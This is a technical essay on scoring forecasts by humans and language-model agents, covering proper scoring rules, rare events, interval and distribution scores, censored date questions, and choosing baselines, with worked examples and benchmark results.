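A seismologist who discovered how to sort weeks into dangerous ones, with an 80% chance of an earthquake, and quiet ones, with a 20% chance, would expect a score of 0.16 on the one-week question. The ignorant agent easily beats that by asking about a month instead. It can also score almost perfectly by picking a single village on a single day and forecasting 0.1%, because a near-certain "no" is as easy to predict as a near-certain "yes".

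A forecaster can be selective about questions without meaning to be. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested agents built on eight models on 287 questions. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some of them, mostly about politics, and the paper scored each run only on the questions it answered. Difficulty varied widely by subject. Converted back to Brier scores, the average agent got about 0.26 on culture, slightly worse than saying 50% every time, and about 0.14 on health. An agent that declined every culture question would rise in the table without forecasting any better. The effect of the missing political questions depends on how hard they were.

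The remedy is for someone other than the forecaster to set the questions, including their time windows, and for the scorer to compare two forecasters only on questions both answered. When technical failures left Grok with forecasts on only 1,300 of the 1,417 questions, Liptay and colleagues compared it with Claude on those 1,300.

Comparing scores question by question on a shared set is also far more precise. On a benchmark of 2,386 past questions, FutureSearch (2026) reports a score of 0.116 for its own system (95% interval 0.109 to 0.123) and 0.120 for Claude Opus 5 (0.113 to 0.128). The overlapping intervals make the two hard to separate, but the difference question by question averages 0.005, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that an interval around a single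 score mostly reflects how hard the questions are. Both agents do badly on the same surprises, and subtracting one score from the other cancels that shared error. In one FutureSearch test, which ran the same model in two software frameworks, the scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.91. At that correlation, the difference varies only about 0.4 times as much as either score.

Some forecasters in a Californian earthquake forecasting experiment left parts of the map blank. Serafini and colleagues warn that scoring only the parts that every forecaster covered can be too restrictive and unfair. This scoring also lets forecasters leave out the places they understand least. It is better to announce in advance that a blank counts as the baseline probability p0. A forecaster who leaves a blank then gets the same score as one who copies the baseline. That score is zero if the scorer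 subtracts the baseline's score on the same question, as information gain and other skill scores do.

### Rare events

The three rules rank agents in much the same order on most news questions. The rankings diverge on events with a probability of 1% or less, which include most of the disasters people want forecast.

Under the Brier score, reporting p when the true probability is q adds an expected penalty of (p − q)². A forecast of 0 therefore adds q², which is less than the penalty for any forecast above 2q. Serafini and colleagues illustrate this with a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to the estimated chance of a quake above magnitude 5.5 near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. A forecast of 0.3% is three times too high, while a forecast of 0 rules out the disaster altogether. Yet the forecast of 0 gets the better Brier score on average, with an expected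 added penalty of 0.000001 against 0.000004. The spherical score has nearly the same weakness, because the angle between the arrows for two small probabilities is almost equal to the difference between the probabilities.

If an event has a 0.1% chance of happening, the Brier score favors a forecast of "never" over one of 0.3%, because it depends on the difference between the forecast and the true probability. The log score depends on their ratio and favors 0.3%. On average, its penalty for 0.3% is only about 0.0009 more than for the true probability, while its penalty for "never" is infinite because the event might happen. FutureSearch describes the same problem with the Brier score at less extreme odds. When the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 3% and 0.3% get nearly the same Brier score, 0.0009 and 0.00001, although an insurer relying on them would charge ten times as much with the first.

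With enough data, "never" would eventually score worse than an honest forecast under the Brier score, but that takes many forecasts. At a true chance of 0.1%, an honest forecaster would need about 16,000 independent forecasts, with about 16 quakes among them, to beat always forecasting 0 by two standard errors. Under the log score, a forecast of 0 receives an infinite penalty at the first quake.

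This severity is also a weakness, because a single outcome can decide a whole contest, and that outcome may be recorded wrongly. In the last section's hand check, the model judge had swapped yes and no on 2 questions in 100. If a judge makes such swaps at random, an agent that honestly says 0.1% expects a log score of −0.146, compared with −0.008 under a perfect judge, so nearly all of its penalty comes from the judge's mistakes. It could do better by saying 2.1%, the chance that the judge will record a yes. A proper rule rewards forecasters for reporting their belief about how the question will *resolve*, and the less reliable the judge, the more this differs from their belief about the event.

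The usual protection is *clipping*, which keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) limits every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, so no log score can fall below −6.9. Some ways of clipping can break propriety. Ye and colleagues examine a version that leaves the forecast unchanged but, when scoring, raises the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% if it was lower. Suppose an agent believes an event has a 0.05% chance. If the event happens, the agent scores −6.9 whether it said 0.05% or 0. If the event doesn't happen, saying 0 earns a perfect score and saying 0.05% earns slightly less. The agent therefore expects a better score from reporting 0 than from reporting its actual belief.

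Moving the forecast itself into the range before scoring it avoids this problem. Every report below 0.1% then gets the same score, so an agent that believes the probability is lower than that can't gain by lying, but it also gains nothing by reporting its exact probability. The L'Aquila figure of 0.1% is exactly at this floor. Anyone scoring rare events should set the floor far below the probabilities that matter, or reject forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% and score all others as stated.

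### The Brier Index

Few people can say whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, propose the Brier Index, which ForecastBench has adopted as its main measure:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)).

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, one who always says 50% scores 50, and one who is certain and wrong every time scores 0. The superforecasters' score of 0.086 becomes 70.6, and the 0.103 of the best AI systems at the time becomes 67.9. Someone who says 70.6% for every event that happens and 29.4% for every event that doesn't has an index of 70.6. The index is not the percentage of forecasts that were right, since a forecaster who says 51% and 49% in the same way is on the right side every time and has an index of 51.

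A score of 50 is also easy to beat. On Liptay and colleagues' questions, always forecasting the 27% base rate would give an index of 55.5. The best agent tested by Wang and colleagues reached 58.4, which is a Brier score of 0.173. Knowing what share of their questions resolved yes would let us tell how much of the gain over 50 took skill.

Taking the square root makes equal improvements in the Brier score count for more as forecasters get better. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted a straight line to AI systems' results on ForecastBench and, from the same forecasts, projected parity with superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and May 2027 on the index. The Forecasting Research Institute later found that parity has probably arrived already, which suggests that both dates were too late.

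Kučinskas and colleagues also state that the index is strictly proper because a higher index always goes with a lower Brier score, but a reader's comment under their post correctly disputes this. The average of a square root is not the square root of the average, so the forecast that minimises the expected Brier score need not maximise the expected index. On a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |p − outcome|), and its expected value is linear in p, so a forecaster who believes 60% does best to report 100%. The rule that awarded p − p0 has the same fault. With two independent questions, each with a believed chance of 60%, the best report is about 73%. With 100 such questions it is about 60.1%, and the distortion no longer matters, unless the outcomes are so closely linked that they amount to only a few separate questions. The index is harmless for presenting a mean Brier score, and it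 ranks forecasters on a fixed set of questions in the same order. It should not serve as a payment or a training reward for single forecasts.

### The same model trained under five rules

All strictly proper rules have the same best answer. To test whether it still matters which one an agent learns from, Turtel and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B separately under five of them. These were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two beta scores, which give extra weight to errors in a chosen part of the probability scale. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities and Beta(8,8) emphasises those around 50%.

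The model trained on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. It produced eight forecasts for each question, and training made the ones that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Turtel and colleagues then tested each version of the model on 965 unseen questions, taking five forecasts per question. Of those 965 questions, 28.5% resolved yes.

| Training rule | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Tokens per answer |
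|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.1653 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Training helped under every rule. The original model was only a little better than a forecaster who answered 28.5% each time, which would score 0.204 on Brier and −0.598 on log. The first four rules differed little, by at most 0.0032 on the Brier score. Beta(8,8) had the worst accuracy and calibration of the five, as one might expect from a rule that hardly distinguishes between 80% and 95%. It also produced the longest answers, with over seven times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as those of the spherical version, so the versions differed in the amount of computation they used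 as well as in reward.

The main comparison used a single training run for each rule, and results vary a good deal by chance between runs, so Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions three times each. The Brier-trained model's small lead on the Brier score disappeared, with averages of 0.1651 for log and 0.1662 for Brier. The three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, which is wider than the gap among the first four rules in the table, so their order on accuracy means very little. Calibration favoured the log rule more consistently, with an average error of 0.043 against 0.066, although one log run was no better calibrated than the Brier runs. In a statistical model of the errors, the Brier-trained forecasts contained more useful information but also more random scatter, and this difference persisted across the repeats. A developer who averages many runs of an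 agent can tolerate scatter and may therefore prefer the Brier-trained version.

One common step in this kind of training can make a proper scoring rule improper. Many systems divide the scores in each group of forecasts by their standard deviation, so that every question counts equally. Turtel and colleagues left this step out, and Ye and colleagues show why that was the right choice. The spread of scores within a group depends on how the event turned out. Suppose an agent's forecasts cluster around 90%, which is the true chance. If the event doesn't happen, the scores are about nine times as spread out as they are if it does. Dividing by the spread therefore makes each failure count for a ninth as much as it should. This shifts the training target from odds of 9 to 1 to odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%, and the target moves closer to 100% as the forecasts follow it.

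Ye and colleagues trained the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once on the Brier score and once on the log score. With the division, both scores steadily worsened during training, and the forecasts became too extreme. The share of questions on which the model's favoured answer was correct barely changed, so counting correct answers would not have revealed the problem.

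## Scoring ranges and dates

A yes-or-no question sets the range of values or dates before anyone answers. When the question is "how much?" or "when?", the forecaster chooses how wide a range to give, so the score has to penalize wider ranges.

### Why coverage is not a score

*Coverage* is the share of questions on which the truth falls inside the stated range. An agent that gives 90% ranges should have coverage of about 90%, and a much lower figure means it is overconfident. Coverage works as a check on calibration but not as a score, because a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026, *QuantSightBench*).

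Requiring coverage of exactly 90% doesn't stop vague predictions from earning credit. On ten questions about next month's oil price, an agent could answer "$0 to $1,000" nine times and "$3.00 to $3.01" once. Its coverage would be 90%, but none of its answers would be informative.

### The interval score

The *interval score* charges for width and for misses on each question. For a range from l to u, stated with confidence 1 − α, it is

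(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the truth falls outside the range),

and lower is better. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each unit of distance outside the range costs 20.

If both oil forecasts from earlier are 90% ranges, the range from $20 to $200 scores 180 wherever the price lands inside it. The range from $70 to $80 scores 10 if the price is inside and 110 if the price is $85. The wide range does better only if the price misses the narrow one by more than $8.50.

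Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the range they actually believe. Raising the top of a 90% range by $1 always adds 1 point to the penalty for width, and it takes 20 points off the penalty for missing whenever the price is above the top. The two effects cancel on average when the chance of a price above the top is one in 20. The same holds at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side and has a 90% chance of containing the price.

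The table shows the expected scores for ranges of different widths when the quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. Every range is centred correctly and stated with 90% confidence.

| Range | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the correct width | 3.3 | 13% | 132.1 |
| Half the correct width | 16.4 | 59% | 62.7 |
| Correct | 32.9 | 90% | 41.3 |
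| Twice the correct width | 65.8 | 99.9% | 65.8 |
| Five times the correct width | 164.5 | 100% | 164.5 |

The correct range extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the centre, so it is 32.9 wide. The truth falls outside it one time in ten, and the average distance outside, counting hits as zero, is 0.42. The interval score multiplies that distance by 20 and adds the resulting 8.4 to the width. Coverage improves with each row of the table, but the interval score is best at the correct width.

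The scorer has to set the confidence level. "Between $70 and $80" might be a 50% range or a 90% range, and the penalty for a miss is five times as high for a 90% range. If agents could choose, an agent that knew the distribution in the table exactly would expect a score of 25 from its 50% range and 41 from its 90% range, so it would choose 50%.

### Scoring the whole distribution

A single range says nothing about which values inside it are more likely. A forecaster can instead give a probability for every threshold, written F(x), the chance that the value turns out to be x or less. Each threshold is then a yes-or-no question with its own Brier score, and the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds these up over all thresholds:

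CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where y is the outcome and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is x or less and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score is in the units of the quantity itself. If the forecaster gives a single number, the CRPS is simply the size of the error.

In the example above, the correct normal distribution has an expected CRPS of 5.6. A distribution five times too wide scores 12.5, one a tenth as wide as the correct one scores 7.5, and a single-number guess at the centre scores 8.0. CRPS ranks these forecasts similarly to the interval score, but its penalties are milder.

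Few forecasters write out a full distribution, and several ranges at different confidence levels are a practical substitute. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the *weighted interval score* that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub used for American case and death forecasts. Each team gave a median m and 11 ranges, with confidence levels from 10% to 98%. With K ranges the score is

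(½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ) / (K + ½),

where ISₖ is the interval score of range k. With many evenly spaced levels it comes close to the CRPS. It also splits into a part for width and parts for guessing too high and too low, which shows why one forecaster beat another.

Bracher and colleagues apply this score to two statistical models that forecast American flu a week ahead in 2016/17. The SARIMA model's 80% ranges covered 88% of outcomes, and the KCDE model's covered all of them. KCDE had the better score, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its ranges were about as wide as SARIMA's and missed less. On coverage alone, SARIMA looks better calibrated, because 88% is closer to 80%.

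### The log density score

The log score also extends to continuous quantities. Any exact value of such a quantity has zero probability, so the *log density score* uses the density, which for a date question is the probability per day. If the event falls within the forecast range, a forecast spread evenly over 100 days gives each day 1% and scores ln 0.01, or −4.6, while one spread evenly over 10 days gives each day 10% and scores −2.3. The vaguer forecast therefore scores 2.3 nats lower (nats are the units of a natural logarithm).

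If the event falls outside the ten days, the sharper forecaster scores minus infinity. An honest forecast usually lies between these extremes. Suppose an agent gives a 70% chance that the event falls within a particular ten days and spreads the other 30% over the remaining 90. If those probabilities are right, its expected score is about one nat higher than the flat 100-day forecast's.

The log density score penalizes an overly narrow forecast far more than an overly wide one. In the normal example, a distribution five times too wide loses 1.1 nats on average, and one ten times too narrow loses 47. An agent unsure of its own accuracy should therefore err toward wider forecasts under this score, more than under the CRPS.

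The log density score depends only on the density at the actual value, while the CRPS and the weighted interval score give credit for being close. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast of 60 hospital beds, give or take 31, with one of 80, give or take 27, when the hospital turns out to need 190. The first gets a slightly better log score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its wider spread puts more density at 190. The second gets a better weighted interval score, 88.9 against 105.3 (lower is better), because it is closer. These weighted interval scores come from Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*, which replaced two wrong figures in the original paper. The second forecast was probably more useful to a hospital manager, since its pessimistic scenario called for 128 beds, compared with 118 in the first.

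Bracher and colleagues note that a score is improper if it credits near misses by counting any probability placed close to the outcome, as the American flu forecasting contest did until 2018/19. Forecasters can then expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is equally likely on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the scorer counts all probability within a day of the outcome. Honest reporting has an expected log score of −0.27, but claiming certainty about Tuesday guarantees a perfect score of 0.

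Density scores can be gamed when a source publishes rounded figures. If a central bank sets rates only in quarter points, a forecaster can put tall, thin spikes of density on those values and earn an almost unlimited score without knowing which one will come up. Asking for the probability of each possible value and using the ordinary log score fixes this.

### When will it happen?

Dates can be treated as numbers of days, so all of these scores apply to them, but the format must also allow for the event never happening. The simplest format is a series of cutoff dates with a final category for "not before closing". Suppose a parliament has to confirm a new prime minister, and the question runs from 1 January to 30 June 2027.

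| Confirmed in | Probability | Probability by the end of the month |
|---|---|---|
| January | 10% | 10% |
| February | 15% | 25% |
| March | 20% | 45% |
| April | 15% | 60% |
| May | 10% | 70% |
| June | 5% | 75% |
| Not before closing | 25% | |

If parliament confirms someone in March, the log score is ln 0.20, or −1.6. The ladder version of the CRPS adds up the Brier scores of the six statements in the last column. The January and February statements are false and the other four are true, so the sum is 0.1² + 0.25² + 0.55² + 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.25², or 0.69. Since each rung is a month long, that is an error of about three weeks. A forecaster who was certain of April would score 1 on the ladder, for one wrong rung, and minus infinity on the log score.

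The scorer must choose the deadlines on the ladder, or forecasters could add easy ones such as "by 2040". The agent should also give probabilities for the whole ladder at once, because an agent that answers each deadline separately may give a later one a lower probability than an earlier one.

A forecast that an event will happen by the end of December needs a different baseline from a forecast that it will happen in December. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening each month until it happens, and an agent says 30% on 1 January 2027. The baseline is about 46% for the event happening by the end of December 2027, but only about 3% for it happening in that month.

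| What the agent gave 30% to | Baseline | Claim multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| It happens by 31 December 2027 | 46% | 0.5 |
| It happens for the first time in December 2027 | 2.8% | 15 |
| It happens in December 2027, whether or not it happened before | 5% | 8 |

The third row assumes that the event can recur at the same rate. As with the readings of "intensify", the hit and the baseline must come from the same row. "By December" is ambiguous, and reading it as "by 1 December" lowers the baseline to 43%. The baseline also shrinks as time passes without the event. If none has occurred by 1 July, the chance of one by the end of the year is 26%, so an agent that still forecasts 30% is slightly above the baseline.

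### Outcomes still unknown at closing

If the event hasn't happened by the closing date, nobody knows when it will. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from medical research, where a study often ends while some patients are still alive. They cut the forecast off at the same point as the observations and score the cut-off forecast. With the log score, an event on a known date earns the logarithm of the density on that date. An event that has not happened earns the logarithm of all the probability placed after the closing date, which would be ln 0.25, or −1.4, in the ladder above.

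With the CRPS, the scorer adds up thresholds only as far as the closing date. If the scorer also included later thresholds for events that did happen, the answer at every later threshold would be yes. A forecaster would then score best by claiming that any event that hadn't happened by closing was certain to happen the next day. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the commonly used survival version of the CRPS is improper, while the log score cut off at closing is proper. Filling in the missing dates from the forecaster's own distribution doesn't work either. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, such scores sometimes ranked a worse forecast above the true distribution.

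Jonkers and colleagues' method assumes that the closing date carries no information about the event. This assumption holds if the date is set in advance. It fails if a source shuts down because of the event, for example if a government stops publishing protest figures once protests spread.

Scoring too early causes a related distortion. Suppose a hundred events each have a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year, and a scorer checks in June. About five will have happened, and the other questions will still be open. If the scorer counts only resolved questions, events forecast at 10% will appear to happen every time. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the effect in 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 had closing dates after the data were collected, but including them raised the frequency of events by 1.47 percentage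 points for a given forecast.

The fix for yes-or-no questions is to score only those whose closing dates have passed, even if others have already resolved. That can mean a long wait. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California in 2008, and a magnitude 7.1 quake struck near Ridgecrest in 2019, where the probability was below 10%. Lehmann prefers to collect a probability for each year, which a scorer could check at any time. If the Ridgecrest risk was constant, a 10% chance over 30 years implies about a 4% chance over the first 11.

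Questions that stay open for months usually let forecasters update, which creates another way to game the score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an employee with a 20% chance of being fired this week and, if that doesn't happen, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. If the score is averaged only over the days until the question resolves, honest forecasts have an expected score of +36. Forecasting 99% in the first week and 5% afterwards has an expected score of +68, because the question can only resolve that week if the employee is fired. Metaculus therefore averages over the whole planned period and counts each day after an early resolution as zero. This gives honest forecasts an expected score of +56, compared with +48 for the 99% strategy.

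### How wide are language models' ranges?

Ranges from language models tend to be too narrow. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, drawn from news published between September 2025 and January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving a 90% range. The share of ranges that contained the correct answer ran from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 questions, chance can't explain even Gemini's 11-point shortfall, though it could account for much of the gap between Gemini and Grok 4, which reached 76.4%.

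Coverage was above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10, and below 65% for most when it was over 100,000. It also fell from 86% on questions where a model searched once to 65% on questions where it searched five times, probably because models search more on hard questions. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the confidence level out of the instructions, GPT-5.4's coverage dropped from 75% to 68%.

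Some of the questions are not really forecasts. One published example asks how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, and they had agreed on the answer, $300 billion, at the UN climate summit in November 2024. Questions like this should raise coverage, since a model may already know the answer. Errors in the answer key would lower coverage, so the models' coverage on genuine forecasts could be somewhat higher or lower than reported.

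Alongside coverage, Qin and Andriushchenko report the average interval score of the logarithms of the answers, so that large quantities don't swamp small ones. Taking logarithms keeps the rule proper. A range from 10 to 100 gets the same width penalty as one from 1,000 to 10,000, and a true value outside the range by a factor of two adds a penalty of 20 × ln 2, or 13.9. The score penalizes width, as it should, but the models' misses added so much to their scores that a very wide range would still have done well. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.32, where lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, an agent that never missed and always gave a range from a thirtieth of its guess to 30 times its guess, such as 10 to 9,000, would score 6.80.

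An agent that gave honest ranges would beat both, so this isn't a flaw in the rule. But a good place in the table may reflect caution more than knowledge, so readers need the widths of the ranges as well as the scores. Sonnet 4.5, for example, gave wide ranges that still missed 32% of the time. The logarithm is also undefined at zero and below, so the formula can't score a range that starts at zero deaths or a fall in prices. It gives a very large penalty to any range that approaches zero, which may be part of the reason several models scored badly on answers between 0 and 1.

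*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that asking small models such as GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level barely changed how often their ranges contained the answer. GPT-4o mini's 90% ranges contained 63% of the answers, and its 99% ranges contained 64%. The questions were estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, rather than forecasts.

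Epstein and colleagues corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. On a set of old questions, they measured how far each answer fell outside its range, counting the distance as negative for answers inside it. They widened every new range at both ends by the distance that would have captured the desired share of the old answers. This brought coverage close to the stated level and improved the average interval score by about 25% for 90% ranges and 59% for 99% ranges. Widening a range earns credit under a proper score only when the range was too narrow. The method assumes that new questions resemble the old ones, which is less safe for forecasts than for puzzles.

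### Benchmarks that ask for a date or a number

The FORECAST benchmark, which Yuan and colleagues built from Metaculus questions, includes 139 questions about dates and 349 about quantities. A model answers each with one date or number and a confidence between 0 and 1. One measure for dates is the error in days, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Confidence doesn't affect this measure, and because the answer must be a single date, the model can't give a wide range.

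The confidence measure does allow vague forecasts to score well. The benchmark turns the model's confidence into a normal distribution around its answer, wider when confidence is low. It puts a second normal distribution around the true answer, whose width depends on how much probability the Metaculus crowd gave that answer. The score is the CRPS-style distance between the two curves, so the best confidence to report is the one that matches the crowd's, even when the evidence available to the model supports a different level.

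Suppose the crowd's uncertainty translates into a standard deviation of 50 days. A model that predicts the right date with a standard deviation of 5 days gets a distance of 9.1. A model that is wrong by 30 days but has the crowd's standard deviation gets a better distance, 5.0. Under the ordinary CRPS, which is measured against the actual date, the first model would score much better.

The benchmark's results provide little evidence about current systems. The largest models had about eight billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues tested each model only on questions that resolved after its training data ended, so the newest models got just four date questions. Nearly all the models scored 1.00 on dates, the worst possible score.

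*SocietyBench* (2026) hides the names and shifts the dates of real events, then asks a model for the calendar date of a later development and, separately, for the probability that something happens within a set window. The question writer chooses the window, so the model can't widen it. The single date can't be vague either, but it doesn't show how confident the model is, so a lucky guess looks the same as a confident one.

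Metaculus asks for the whole distribution. It added numeric questions to its tournament for AI bots in early 2025, Wilson and Bash report, and required the bots to submit continuous distributions. Metaculus considered scores that give credit for near misses but settled on the log density. It rescales each question's range to a length of 1 and computes

100 × (ln(density at the outcome) − ln(baseline density)) / 2.

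The baseline is a flat distribution over the range, with a density of 1 if the outcome can't fall outside it. If it can, the baseline sets aside 5% for each open end, and an outcome beyond that end is scored as a yes-or-no question about whether the value would land there. This method scores the surprising outcomes that FORECAST discards. Metaculus also adds a uniform density of 0.01 to every forecast and limits how sharp a forecast can be, so scores run from −230 to +183.

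A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores zero, and halving the spread adds about 35 points if the outcome still falls inside. The weakness is that scores also depend on the range the question writer chooses. Suppose a question about next month's oil price allows anything from $0 to $200, and a forecaster who knows only that oil usually costs $50 to $110 spreads probability evenly over those prices. If the price lands there, the forecaster scores +60, well above the +14 median for numeric and date questions on the site in 2023. If the question had allowed prices up to $1,000, the same forecast would have scored +141.

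## Choosing the baseline a forecast must beat

A scorer who wants to reward knowledge has to choose the baseline as carefully as the question. The oil forecaster who scored +60 on Metaculus knew only what any newspaper reader knows, and earned the score because the baseline, a flat distribution from $0 to $200, is easy to beat.

### Information gain

The simplest way to build a baseline into a score is to subtract the baseline's log score from the forecaster's on the same question. The difference is the *information gain*:

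ln(p/p0) if the event happens, and ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)) if it does not.

A positive value means that the forecaster gave what happened a higher probability than the baseline did. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects to gain

[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] − [q ln p0 + (1 − q) ln(1 − p0)].

The first bracket is the expected log score, which peaks at p = q. The second bracket doesn't contain p, so if the scorer fixes p0 beforehand, that bracket is constant, the best report is still q, and information gain is strictly proper.

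Scoring against a baseline also removes the reward for broad windows. In Sichuan and Yunnan, an agent that knew only the base rate could improve its Brier score from 0.25 to 0.004 by stretching its window from one week to eight. If the baseline covers the same window, then p equals p0, both ratios are 1, and the agent gains zero at every width, whether or not a quake comes. The seismologist who could tell weeks with an 80% chance of a quake from weeks with a 20% chance would gain 0.193 nats a week on average, which means typically giving the actual outcome 1.21 times the probability that the baseline does (e^0.193 ≈ 1.21).

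### One forecast against three baselines

Suppose an agent gives a 90% chance that a parliament will pass its budget by the legal deadline. The parliament has met the deadline in 22 of the past 25 years, or 88%. The price on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, implies a 93% chance. The parliament then passes the budget on time.

| Baseline | p0 | Gain if the budget passes | Gain if it doesn't | Average gain if the true chance is 90% |
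|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | +0.588 | −1.609 | +0.368 |
| Past frequency | 88% | +0.022 | −0.182 | +0.002 |
| Market price | 93% | −0.033 | +0.357 | +0.006 |

The same forecast scores much better than a coin flip, barely better than the past rate, and slightly worse than the market. Scoring worse than the market here doesn't show that 90% was wrong. If the true chance was 90%, the agent would beat the market on average, but all of its gain would come from the one budget in ten that fails. It would take about 1,400 independent questions like this one for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

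### "Never a tornado"

A dispute over tornado forecasts shows why a score needs a baseline. In the spring of 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado" for districts east of the Rocky Mountains.

| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6%. The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert soon pointed out that anyone who had said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

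Finley did have some skill. Tornadoes occurred after 28% of his warnings but in only 1.8% of all cases, and 100 warnings issued at random would have caught about two tornadoes instead of 28. If Finley had said 28% with each warning and 0.85% otherwise, his average information gain over a constant 1.8% would have been 0.022 nats per forecast. This slightly overstates his skill because those probabilities come from the results themselves. A forecaster who said 0% every time would have received an infinite penalty at the first tornado.

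### Candidates for the baseline

A coin-flip baseline, which gives every possible answer equal probability, needs no data and leaves no choices to dispute. It can identify models that forecast worse than an uninformed guess, as some do. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds, where the testers could compare each forecast with the event's true chance. On questions whose true chance was not close to 0 or 100%, the models' average penalty for missing that chance was 0.141 on the Brier scale, compared with 0.075 for always saying 50%. The testers had spread the true chances evenly, which favors a constant 50%. After they reweighted the questions to correct for this, the penalties were 0.143 and 0.096.

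On most question sets, a coin flip is too easy a baseline to beat. On Liptay and colleagues' questions, always answering 27% would score 0.11 nats per question better than always answering 50%.

Using the past frequency removes that free credit. It also allows a fairer comparison between forecasts of common and rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions at a 50% base rate and 50 at a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly and says 50% on the rest, for a Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves its Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its overall score is about 0.10, which looks much better. If the second forecaster's probabilities are calibrated, the two have nearly equal information gain over the base rates, at 0.099 and 0.108 nats per question.

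A "no change" baseline suits questions about things that usually stay the same. For example, ForecastBench asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record a month later, and an agent that says yes shows little skill. The scorer should state this baseline as a probability, such as the share of similar records that lasted a month, because a baseline of 100% would give any less certain forecaster an infinite gain the first time something changed.

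A statistical model can also account for trends, seasons and recent events. Seismologists often use a model called ETAS, in which each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of more nearby. A forecaster scored against it earns no credit for predicting ordinary aftershocks. But someone has to build the model, tune it well and freeze it before the test.

The crowd is a good baseline if many people answer the same question and the crowd has no more information than the forecaster had. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecast with the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people, so the baseline can't reflect later news. *Scoring Rules*, a guide on the Alignment Forum, warns that scoring against the crowd encourages people to answer only the questions where they think they know more than the crowd. Counting each unanswered question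 as if the forecaster had given the baseline's forecast works here too.

A market price is usually the hardest of these to beat, because traders lose money when they are wrong. Prices change, so the scorer has to specify the exact time of the price used. On ForecastBench, entrants see a price about ten days old, but the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the two on 3,175 resolved questions and found a Brier score of 0.0843 for the older price and 0.0767 for the newer one. That gap is nearly half the margin by which the superforecasters beat the newer price on their own questions.

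A scorer can combine baselines by using the best one available for each question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this for 400 ForecastBench questions, using market prices where they existed and past frequencies elsewhere. This baseline uses no language model, yet it reached a Brier Index of 69.9. Of four AI agents, only Murphy's beat it by more than chance could explain, with a lead of 3.4 points.

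### Why subtracting is safer than dividing

Weather forecasters and seismologists often express improvement over a baseline as a ratio, the *Brier skill score*:

1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(baseline's Brier score).

This reads like a percentage improvement, which makes it popular, but it can be improper. On a single question the baseline's Brier score is (1 − p0)² if the event happens and p0² if it doesn't, so dividing by it gives the two outcomes different weights. A forecaster who believes q expects the best skill score by reporting the p that satisfies

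p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × (p0/(1 − p0))².

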